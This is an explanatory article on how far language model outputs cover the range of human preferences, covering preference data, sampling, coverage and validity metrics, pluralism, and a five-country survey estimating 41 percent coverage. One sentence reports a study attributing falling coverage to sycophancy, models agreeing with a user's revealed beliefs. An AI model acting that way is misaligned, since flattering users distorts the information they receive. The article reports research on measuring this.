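# How Well Language Model Outputs Cover the Range of Human Preferences

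## Preferences, rankings and the answers a model gives

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text in reply to a written request, or *prompt*. Two people who type the same prompt may want quite different replies. A model's *coverage* is the share of this variety that its replies match, and researchers have tried to estimate it for current models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and estimated that the English replies of 21 models matched 41 percent of human preference scores.

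They explain the problem with an invented example in which someone types "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like the chatbot to affirm their spiritual beliefs with a reply such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". Others would like a secular reply, such as "Remember that healing takes time". Which one a model should give depends on the user, and no test of accuracy will settle it because neither reply contains an error.

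### Choices, rankings, ratings and opinions

A preference is a comparison. A person who prefers a religious reply to a secular one would pick the religious reply if offered both, although she may dislike both. Her preference is therefore always relative to a *candidate set*, the answers that a researcher gave her to choose from.

Suppose that the candidate set has four replies to the prompt about loss: a religious one, a secular one, one that mixes the two, and one that only gives the number of a grief helpline. The simplest method is to ask a user to choose one. If she picks the religious reply, the researcher learns that she prefers it to each of the other three, which settles three of the six possible pairs but not how she would order the rest. A full *preference ranking* settles all six. Four replies allow 24 rankings but only four choices, so people who make the same choice can still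 disagree about the order of the other three. One religious user might put the mixed reply second, and another might put it last because she finds it insincere. A model that never produces the religious reply but often produces the mixed one serves the first user far better than the second, and a researcher who recorded only single choices would not see the difference.

Unlike a ranking, a rating can show how strongly a person prefers one reply to another. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 that the participants could not see. Sorting such scores produces a ranking, but the scores can't be recovered from the ranking. Scores of 95, 90, 88 and 85 give the same ranking as scores of 95, 20, 10 and 5, but only the person who gave the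 second set would mind much if she got her second choice. Ratings are noisier, however. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider is more demanding than making a choice, and that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, since one person may give a 70 where another would give an 85.

A survey opinion is different from a preference among chatbot replies. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether they agree that men make better business executives than women. A person's answer records a belief about men and women, but not which of four chatbot replies she would like when she asks for help with an application for a management job. A general outlook also does not always indicate what someone wants from a particular request. A devout person may want a prayer when she grieves and plain arithmetic when she asks about her budget.

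Even what people say they want from chatbots is a poor guide to what they pick. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated how important various qualities were to them before seeing any replies, and later rated the same qualities as reasons for the choices they had just made. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, though the design of the task may partly explain this. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They differed more on how much it matters that a model shares their values, with scores forming something close to a bell curve around 54.

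### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The number τ is the *temperature*. If there are only two possible next words, and at a temperature of 1 "time" has a probability of 90 percent and "faith" has 10 percent, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to about 99 to 1. Raising it to 2 changes the split to 75 to 25. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word.

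*Temperature sampling* means drawing several complete answers in this way, each independently. The answers will differ in wording but may not differ in anything a reader cares about. Zhang and colleagues print four answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave, at a temperature of 1, to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four begin with "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, opened all four of its answers with almost the same two sentences. Neither set includes an answer for a user who would rather be told firmly to get back to work. Raising the temperature does not reliably fix this, because the randomness applies to individual tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared several temperature settings and found no consistent relation between the setting and the range of values in the answers.

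All of this concerns the *default response*, the one a model gives when the prompt contains no instruction about values, persona or audience. A model whose default reply to a grieving user is secular may still write a good religious one on request. Default responses reflect a narrow range of values, but Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that the models they tested do not lack knowledge of others.

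### How human comparisons enter training

Developers first train a chatbot model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it so that its answers are more like the ones people choose. For the adjustment they need a *preference dataset*, which is a collection of prompts, each with a few candidate answers (typically four at most) and a record of which one somebody preferred.

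Several methods use such records to train the model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the chosen answers. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use people's past choices to train a separate *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would score a new answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A more recent variant, group relative policy optimization, samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

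Whatever the method, a model can learn only from comparisons that people were able to make. If the religious reply almost never appears among the candidates, people who want it can rarely choose it, and the dataset will barely reflect their preference. Pooling different people's choices adds a second problem. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that training on human feedback usually assumes the model should fit an "average" preference, and so treats differences between people as noise. Many datasets make this hard to avoid. A widely used one from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 people but does not record who made each choice.

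The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues built, records each person's preferences separately. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. All of them completed a survey about their background and values, and 1,396 then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the first prompt of each conversation. The participant scored each reply on a slider and continued with the model that scored highest. Every score is linked to a pseudonymous profile, so researchers can check whether, say, older or religious participants liked different replies.

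PRISM has gaps that bear on coverage. All its participants speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated. They also instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to set out several points of view. PRISM has plenty of evidence about what different people ask and how they score the replies, but it cannot show two people disagreeing over the same four replies, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person judged each set.

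### Two dimensions of values

Answers can differ in length, tone, politics and other ways, so anyone measuring their variety has to choose which differences to measure. Zhang and colleagues took their dimensions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world in waves since the early 1980s. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), two major dimensions sum up how belief systems differ between societies. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified them using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind the answers to many questions. They applied it to questions on topics such as the importance of God in one's life, national pride, and whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified.

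One dimension runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values. People at the traditional end stress religion, parent-child ties, deference to authority and national pride, while people at the secular-rational end put less weight on all of these. Zhang and colleagues' survey included the prompt "Help me talk to my mom." The traditional answer recommends respect and deference, on the grounds that a parent deserves obedience and gratitude. The secular-rational answer treats the conversation as a problem to solve by identifying the issues, gathering information and weighing the possible solutions on their merits.

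The other dimension runs from *survival* to *self-expression* values. Survival values prioritize economic and physical security, and are associated with low trust and wariness of outsiders. Self-expression values prioritize individual autonomy, tolerance, gender equality and a say in public decisions. In another of the survey's prompts, the chatbot has to play a travel journalist and name this year's favourite destinations. The survival answer lists Singapore and Switzerland for their safety and stability, while the self-expression answer lists Berlin, Tokyo and New Orleans for their nightlife and artistic energy.

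These everyday versions are much milder than the poles they stand for. For example, the survival answer to a question about budgeting is to cut inessential spending and put at least a tenth of one's income into an emergency fund. A person can like that advice without being wary of foreigners. The axes also come from differences between whole societies, so they may not distinguish between individuals judging chatbot replies. This was one reason Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey.

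The World Values Survey reports that populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer, better educated and longer-lived, and it calls this moral progress. Someone who agrees may be less troubled to find models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. Researchers can use the survey's two dimensions for measurement without accepting that judgement.

### From opinion polls to judgements of answers

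The first large studies gave models existing opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. It compared the probabilities that nine models gave to each answer option with the responses of the US public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did the same for one Anthropic model with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Later studies asked people about model answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for this approach: nobody knows how general attitudes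 translate into preferences over chatbot replies, and the values a model expresses in a multiple-choice test often differ from those in its ordinary writing.

### Three kinds of pluralism

One GlobalOpinionQA question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. About 83 percent of Russian and 49 percent of Turkish respondents chose the economy. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave that option a probability of 1.35 percent. Most readers will feel that the model's answer leaves something out, but what a better model would do is less obvious. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims.

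Under *Overton pluralism*, a model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model asked about democracy and the economy would set out the case for each, and perhaps also the view that neither lasts long without the other. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and too broad a standard puts fringe views on a level with well-supported ones.

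*Steerable pluralism* means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when a user requests it. For example, a user who asks for the view of a shopkeeper who lived through a currency collapse would get a convincing argument for putting the economy first, without a lecture on elections. The model may produce a caricature instead. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a probability of 73.9 percent to "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31 percent of Russian respondents had given.

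With *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the population is adults in Turkey, about 49 of every 100 separate responses should favour the economy, and if it is adults in Russia, about 83 should. Sorensen and colleagues think this is mainly useful for simulating a population, for instance to test a questionnaire before sending it to real people. It suits a single conversation less well, because the grieving user gets only one reply, and a model that matched the population perfectly could still give a religious person the secular one. It also requires choosing which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world. For most open-ended prompts, there are also no figures on how people would respond.

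## What coverage measures and what it does not

Coverage is a fraction. Its denominator is a reference set collected from people, which may consist of answers, viewpoints or preferences, and its numerator is the part of that set that a model's outputs match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on how models represent disagreement, define it alongside a second fraction, *validity*:

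Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

H is the set of views that people hold, M is the set that the model produced, and M ∩ H is the set of views in both. The bars stand for the number of views in a set. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model produced, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. Sorensen and colleagues had already suggested both as measures of Overton pluralism, using the usual statistical names recall (for coverage) and precision (for validity).

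Suppose people hold four views on a question. A model that produces only two of them has a coverage of 50 percent and a validity of 100 percent. If it produces 40 views that include all four, its coverage rises to 100 percent and its validity falls to 10 percent. Extra outputs can never lower coverage, because the denominator includes only what people said, so a model can raise its coverage by producing more views. The user would then have to find the four views people hold among the 40. Rephrasing one popular view many times would inflate validity, unless the researcher merges paraphrases before counting, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend.

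*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) illustrates the two fractions with a creativity test that asks for uses of a rope. Four human answers are "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model's three answers are "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer matches both human lasso answers, and its second matches the swing. No model answer matches the belt, so coverage is 3/4. The lash matches no human answer, so validity is 2/3.

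The numerators differ here because one output can match several human answers. If a researcher merged the two lasso answers into a single use before counting, coverage would measure the share of ideas matched instead of the share of answers. It would drop to 2/3, although neither the people nor the model wrote anything different.

Validity also depends on which people the researcher happened to ask. A rope can serve as a lash, and a fifth person might have mentioned that use. In the full rope test, about 10 percent of the answers in one human sample had no match in another human sample of the same size. At a low temperature, only about 3 percent of the models' answers fell outside the human range. A model can achieve very high validity by keeping to the most common answers.

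### What the figure depends on

A coverage figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the reference set, the outputs, the rule for matching them and the number of samples. Changing any of these can move the figure by tens of percentage points.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six distinct viewpoints among Americans asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. In the paper's example, an answer reflects only two of them: that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61 percent of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5 percent held. This answer covers 33 percent of the viewpoints (unweighted coverage) but about 66 percent of the people (weighted coverage). Unweighted coverage counts rare and common views equally, while weighted coverage hardly changes if a model omits every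 view that few people hold.

The size of the unit matters as well. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared model-written book reviews with human ones from the website Goodreads. Their software grouped sentences with similar meanings into "aspects" of each book. It then grouped whole reviews into five "perspectives" according to the aspects they combined. An aspect or a perspective counted as covered if it turned up in at least one of the model's reviews. These are the results when each model wrote every review in the character of a different invented person:

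| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 98% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 40% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 50% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite order. Gemini's reviews mention almost everything that human reviewers mention, but they combine those points in few of the ways that people do. The reversal may not hold elsewhere, because the differences in the right-hand column are small compared with the variation between books, and the researchers chose the number of perspectives. The gap between the columns is much harder to dismiss, since a fresh set of human reviews covered 98 percent of the perspectives.

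Some researchers use model outputs, rather than human responses, as the reference set. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for the best solution to the climate crisis and compared each finished model with its *base model*, the version that has only learned to predict text. Both versions answer identical prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of later training. They argue that the comparison probably understates the narrowing relative to people, because a base model is already a compressed and filtered record of what people have written. A solution that no base model mentions is missing from the reference set, so the comparison would not detect its absence from the finished models.

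Matching rules differ just as widely. Yang and colleagues use an *encoder*, a program that turns each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A human answer counts as covered if a model's answer lies within a set distance of it. At their main setting, the models covered on average 40 percent as many of the human rope answers as a human sample of the same size did. A shorter distance lowered this to 21 percent, and a longer one raised it to 60 percent. The choice of encoder also changed the results. Average coverage for the same short pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction was 47 percent with one encoder and 56 percent with another.

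Poole-Dayan and colleagues ask people directly instead of using encoders. They group participants by which of one another's statements they agree with, and each participant rates from 1 to 5 to what extent a model's answer represents their perspective. In principle, a viewpoint is covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but the study actually requires their average rating to be at least 4. A viewpoint can miss that threshold even when most of its holders feel represented. For example, if six of ten people give a rating of 4 and the other four give a 1, the average is only 2.8.

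Coverage can change with the prompt and the settings. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, average coverage of inventive uses for a rope rose from 21 to 50 percent, while validity fell from 97 to 92 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature had no consistent effect on the range of values in chatbot replies, so better coverage of rope uses is weak evidence of better coverage of values. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) checked how many of the distinct claims in real online discussions a model's answer included. They found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, and they attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

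Finally, coverage rises with the number of samples. If a model expresses a view in a proportion p of its answers, the chance that the view appears at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A view that a model expresses 5 percent of the time has a 19 percent chance of appearing in four answers, a 40 percent chance in ten and a 99 percent chance in a hundred. A researcher who drew only four answers would usually record the view as missing. In the rope test, 200 answers from Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, covered 33 percent of the human reference set, and 2,000 answers covered 62 percent. Samples of the same sizes from a second group of people covered 63 and 89 percent, so those figures are a fairer standard for the model than 100 percent.

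### Matching proportions

A model can express every view that people hold and still express them in the wrong proportions. The usual measure of this is a distance between two distributions, and the simplest is the *total variation distance*:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the two distributions give to answer y, and the sum runs over all the answers. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

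Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people choose among three answers in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). The differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.1. The model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose, even though the distance is small. A prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is the same distance from the human shares but includes all three answers. The distance alone therefore does not show whether a model gets the size of a minority wrong or leaves the minority out.

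Conversely, a model can cover every answer and still match the human shares poorly. A model that answers in the proportions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives all three answers some chance, so its coverage is complete with enough samples. But its distance from the human shares is 0.28, and someone who draws ten answers has an 82 percent chance of seeing only the most popular one.

One remedy is to report the less popular answers separately. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which tests ways of predicting survey responses in different countries, reports one distance for all the answers and another that leaves out the most popular one. It also separates questions on which more than 60 percent of people agree from those that divide people more evenly, because a model that concentrates on one answer makes only a small error when nearly everyone chose that answer.

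Small minorities are hard to measure in human survey data as well. If a survey reached only 20 people in some group, "one in ten" means two people. Even if 10 percent of the group holds a view, a sample of that size would include nobody who holds it about 12 percent of the time. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to treat human percentages as estimates and to report how many people each one is based on.

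A perfect overall match can also hide large errors about particular groups. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a population consists of two equal-sized groups choosing between options A and B. In the first group 80 percent of people prefer A, and in the second 20 percent do. When told which group to represent, a model reverses them, choosing A 20 percent of the time for the first and 80 percent for the second. Averaged over the two groups, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the total variation distance for the population is 0. Measuring coverage would not reveal the error either, because both options appear in the model's answers for both groups. The error shows up only when each group is compared separately, which gives a distance of 0.6 for both.

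### Steering, wording and neutrality

Coverage of default responses is a poor guide to what a model can say on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested how training affects both. Its questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as collectivism and individualism. Models trained to favour the same end every time soon chose it by default on nearly all new questions. Further training also made them worse at following instructions to answer from the opposite end, mostly because they could no longer tell which option expressed it. Training them only to recognise which option expressed which end then restored much of this ability, but their default answers stayed mostly as one-sided as before. Commercial training mixes many objectives and is rarely so one-sided, but the experiment shows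 that steerability can recover without a comparable improvement in default coverage.

A model can change its answers a great deal in response to an instruction without following it faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the model's distance from the relevant group before and after the instruction, and subtracting the second distance from the first. Suppose 30 percent of a group approves of something, and the model approves 10 percent of the time by default but 70 percent of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The distance rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the score is −0.2, which means the instruction made the answers less accurate. Durmus and colleagues' model similarly overshot when asked to answer as someone from Russia.

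Variety of wording is easier to measure than coverage and easily mistaken for it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the language model Olmo 3. On story-writing prompts, a version trained to reason before answering produced stories that were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning than the base model's. A measure of how varied the word sequences were rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average difference in meaning between stories from the same version fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

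Even a model whose answers vary in meaning may not cover the range of human answers, because its answers can differ from one another in ways unrelated to how people's answers differ. Yang and colleagues compared ten combinations of model and temperature. The combinations that produced more varied fan fiction tended to cover more of the human writing, but the correlation was only 0.35 with the main encoder, compared with 0.65 and 0.78 with two others. Internal variety is at best a rough proxy for coverage, and measuring it does not show which human answers are missing.

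Coverage also differs from political neutrality, which researchers often measure by asking people whether a model's answers favour one side. A bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while representing neither side's reasons, and an answer that explains an unpopular position sympathetically can seem biased. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study's ratings of political slant, using the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted towards the Democrats, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that coverage and neutrality conflict. It also gives no support for using neutrality as a substitute for coverage.

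A model's average political position also doesn't show the range of views it will express. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi argue that audits should map which political views a model will express, which it will stay neutral on and which it will refuse to endorse. Two models could have the same average position even if one would argue for views across the spectrum and the other only for moderate ones. This range is closer to coverage than an average is, but a view that a model expresses for a particular task may never appear in its default responses.

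### One answer or many

A model can cover three views by setting out all three in every answer, or by giving one view per answer and varying which one it gives. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of Overton pluralism allows both, since it applies to a set of responses or to a single response that combines them.

A user who asks once gets all three views from the first model but only one from the second. The second model's variety is visible only to someone who samples many answers, such as a researcher or a developer choosing answers for people to compare. Combining preferences in one answer works better for opinions than for other preferences. One answer can explain several positions on gun control, but it can't satisfy both a user who wants a brief reply and one who wants a detailed reply.

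Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, proposed that training moves variety from differences between answers into single answers that present several views. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the version trained for chat. One of their two question sets had 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. They drew five answers to each question from each model and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model gave many more answers that presented both sides, and its five answers to a question agreed with one another more often. The chat model's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model's.

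Lake and colleagues also looked for useful information that the chat model had lost. They used GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it already appeared in the chat model's answer. Base-model answers with a lot of content missing from the chat model's answer were mostly unhelpful ones, such as fragments of computer code. They concluded that the apparent loss of variety came largely from removing bad answers and merging good ones.

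This is reassuring only within narrow limits. The models had at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards, and all the questions were in English. A label of "both" is also a weak test of coverage, since the gun control question had six viewpoints. The reference set was the base model's own output, so the test could not detect views that people hold but the base model never expressed, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge. Their title describes the starting point as distributional pluralism, but they did not compare the base model's answers with those of any human population. They showed that its answers varied, but not that they varied in the right proportions.

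Later work confirms that answers to the same prompt become more alike, but it casts doubt on the explanation. Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the loss of variety comes from removing bad answers, using tasks whose answers a computer can check. When they counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. Removing bad answers therefore accounts for most of the loss on the programming problems but little of it on the instruction test.

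Contested questions have no correct answer to check outputs against. On prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, answers from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 varied 78 percent less in meaning than the base model's. Lake and colleagues could still be right, because 16 answers that all explain the same three views would also be nearly identical in meaning. The reasoning model's answers to these prompts still tended to contradict one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or inconsistency. A version trained to reply directly gave answers that contradicted one another less.

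The people whose views are at stake should judge whether single answers have become broad enough to make up for the loss. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked them about eight newer models, whose single answers covered about 39 percent of the viewpoints on average. Most viewpoints were therefore missing from the answer a user would see, though chat training may still have raised coverage, since they did not test base models. Developers can also train for coverage directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a single small model to include several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system had combined a main model with several specialised ones to do this.

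## The five-country survey and its estimate of 41 percent

To get their estimate, Zhang and colleagues gave people and models the same everyday prompts. People chose among four prepared answers, models wrote their own, and the researchers scored both sets of answers on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. They wanted to know whether the answers that developers usually collect from models vary enough for people to show what they prefer. They did not try to give a full account of the values that models express.

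### The exploratory study

Earlier research suggested four dimensions on which people might want different things from a chatbot. Two were the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The others were individualism versus collectivism, and traditional versus progressive views of gender roles and the family. To see which of these mattered in practice, Zhang and colleagues recruited about 200 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The participants used Remesh, an online platform where people write answers and vote on one another's.

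Each participant judged prepared answers to ten prompts, and anyone who liked none of them could describe a better one. Participants then wrote the answers they would want for four more prompts. The researchers noted which values each written answer reflected, including values outside the four dimensions. This let them check whether their choice of dimensions had left anything out, which they could not have learned from a fixed list of options alone.

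In the exploratory study, the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly, and the researchers built 70 percent of the main survey around them. The evidence for this choice is weak because the samples were small and unrepresentative and each person saw only 14 prompts. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed values that appeared in neither the prepared answers nor what participants wrote. The study is good evidence that people differ on these two dimensions, but much weaker evidence that they differ most on them.

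### The main survey

The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Professional translators put the English prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In India, half the participants read them in Hindi and half in English, according to their preference. Outside the United States, the researchers dropped a few prompts that made little sense there, such as a request for help with the SAT, the American university admissions test.

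The 60 prompts cover common uses of chatbots, such as writing, planning, jokes and personal advice. They include questions about who the Normans were and whether leather jackets are still cool. According to the labels in the paper's appendix, 18 prompts belong to the traditional versus secular-rational dimension, 24 to survival versus self-expression, 15 to individualism versus collectivism and three to gender roles. The estimate uses only the 42 prompts in the first two groups.

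Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers to every prompt, each two or three sentences long. One was its default response. For the others, the researchers asked it for several answers that reflected different perspectives on a given dimension. They repeated this for all four dimensions and looked for the dimension that gave the most distinct and equally plausible answers. They then picked three answers by hand and labelled them, normally as the two poles of the dimension and a balanced answer between them. A few sets depart from this pattern, such as one for a prompt about the chatbot's capabilities, where two of the three answers are labelled "secular-rational" and none is labelled "traditional".

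Each participant saw a random 20 of the 60 prompts and chose a favourite answer to each. On average, six of these prompts were on the traditional dimension and eight on the survival dimension.

### From one prompt to a score

The prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" belongs to the traditional versus secular-rational dimension. Participants could choose among these four answers:

| Content of the answer | Label | Code |
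|---|---|---|
| Diligence and hard work as essential virtues, with an offer to break the work into steps and draw up a schedule | Traditional | 0 |
| A friendly yes, because a break can restore focus, followed by a plan for getting back to work and perhaps a timer | Balanced | 0.5 |
| Reassurance that everybody gets stuck, a recommendation of self-compassion and a question about self-care | Secular-rational | 1 |
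| A friendly yes and an offer to take the user's mind off the task (Llama's default response) | Secular-rational | Left out |

The third answer uses little science or logic, so it presumably got its label because it puts the user's well-being ahead of duty. On the other dimension, a self-expression answer counts as 1 and a survival answer as 0. For the prompt "What should I have for dinner?", the survival answer suggests a quick pasta dish or stir-fry, and the self-expression answer presents dinner as a chance to indulge one's cravings.

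A participant's score on a dimension is the average code of the answers she chose. Suppose she judged six prompts on the traditional dimension and picked the default response twice, the traditional answer twice, the balanced answer once and the secular-rational answer once. The main analysis ignores her two default choices, so her score is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375, somewhat on the traditional side. If her choices on the other dimension average 0.6, her position is the point (0.375, 0.6) on a square map whose sides run from 0 to 1. Someone who always picks the balanced answer is in the middle of the map, as is someone who alternates between the poles.

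Zhang and colleagues left out the default responses because most of them leaned secular-rational or self-expressive. Counting them would have given participants two chances to choose an answer from that side and only one from the other. Excluding them removed a large part of the data, since participants chose the default 35 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the country.

The remaining choices were spread widely across the map. In every country, the scores had a single peak near the balanced position, and a substantial share of people were clearly in each of the four quadrants. The countries were very similar, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. In the United States, for example, many people preferred traditional answers and many others preferred secular-rational ones.

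### Scoring the models

The 21 models received the same prompts but no prepared answers. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, writing freely as it would for an ordinary user. The researchers then needed to place these answers on the same scale as people's choices without reading thousands of them.

They used a model judge built on GPT-4o. For each comparison, the judge received the prompt, the model's answer, the balanced answer that participants had seen, and a description of the dimension from the World Values Survey's website. It then picked the answer that was more secular-rational or, on the other dimension, more self-expressive. The model's answer scored 1 if the judge picked it and 0 if the judge picked the balanced answer.

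Because the order of two answers can affect the verdict, GPT-4o judged each pair twice, once in each order. When the verdicts conflicted, the researchers used the one GPT-4o had given the higher probability. An answer scored 0.5 only if the two probabilities were equal. A model that wrote a balanced answer would therefore usually score 0 or 1, even though a person could score 0.5 by choosing a similarly balanced one.

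On the procrastination prompt, for example, GPT-4o's friendly replies contain no plan for getting back to work, unlike the balanced answer, so the judge would probably rate them as more secular-rational and give them a 1. Zhang and colleagues print four answers to this prompt from each of six models. All 24 agree to chat, and none presents hard work as a virtue. The one closest to the traditional answer, from Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, suggests using the conversation constructively so that the user feels the time was well spent.

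A model's score for one run is the average of its answers to all the prompts on a dimension, with one answer per prompt. If the judge found 13 of the 18 answers on the traditional dimension more secular-rational than the balanced ones and the other five more traditional, the score would be 13/18, or about 0.72. Each of the 21 models was run 20 times in each language, which gives 420 points on the map per language. Google's Gemini models refused a few prompts because their output had begun to reproduce training data, and the researchers left those prompts out of the Gemini averages.

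In English, almost all points fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive quadrant. No model scored on the survival side of the map in any of its 20 runs. The pattern was similar in three of the other four languages, but in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Models could have given some traditional or survival answers and still produced these averages. A model that gives a secular-rational answer three times out of four, independently on each of the 18 prompts, would average on the traditional side in only about one run in 200, even though a quarter of its answers would be traditional. An average over many prompts shows which way a model leans, and it changes little from run to run even if the individual answers do.

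Zhang and colleagues tested the judge by having it compare the prepared answers, which they had labeled themselves. It was 88 to 91 percent accurate on the survival dimension, depending on the language, and 80 to 84 percent accurate on the traditional dimension. In English, it got about one in five comparisons wrong on the traditional dimension, even though the researchers had selected those answers for being clearly distinct.

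If the judge's errors were equally common in both directions, they would pull every model towards the middle of the map. At 80 percent accuracy, a model whose answers were all secular-rational would score about 0.8 instead of 1. Such errors could hide a cluster of models at one end but not create one. But a judge that defaulted to one label in unclear cases could produce a false cluster, and the overall accuracy figure does not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between models.

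### How the 41 percent is calculated

The calculation starts from the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension. Call these s_min for secular-rational values and e_min for self-expression values. A person counts as covered if her own scores are at least as high as both:

Coverage = (number of people with s ≥ s_min and e ≥ e_min) / (number of people)

On the map, the two minimums mark the lower left corner of a rectangle that extends to the upper right corner of the square. Coverage is the share of people inside the rectangle, which was 41 percent for the models' English answers. The other 59 percent were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

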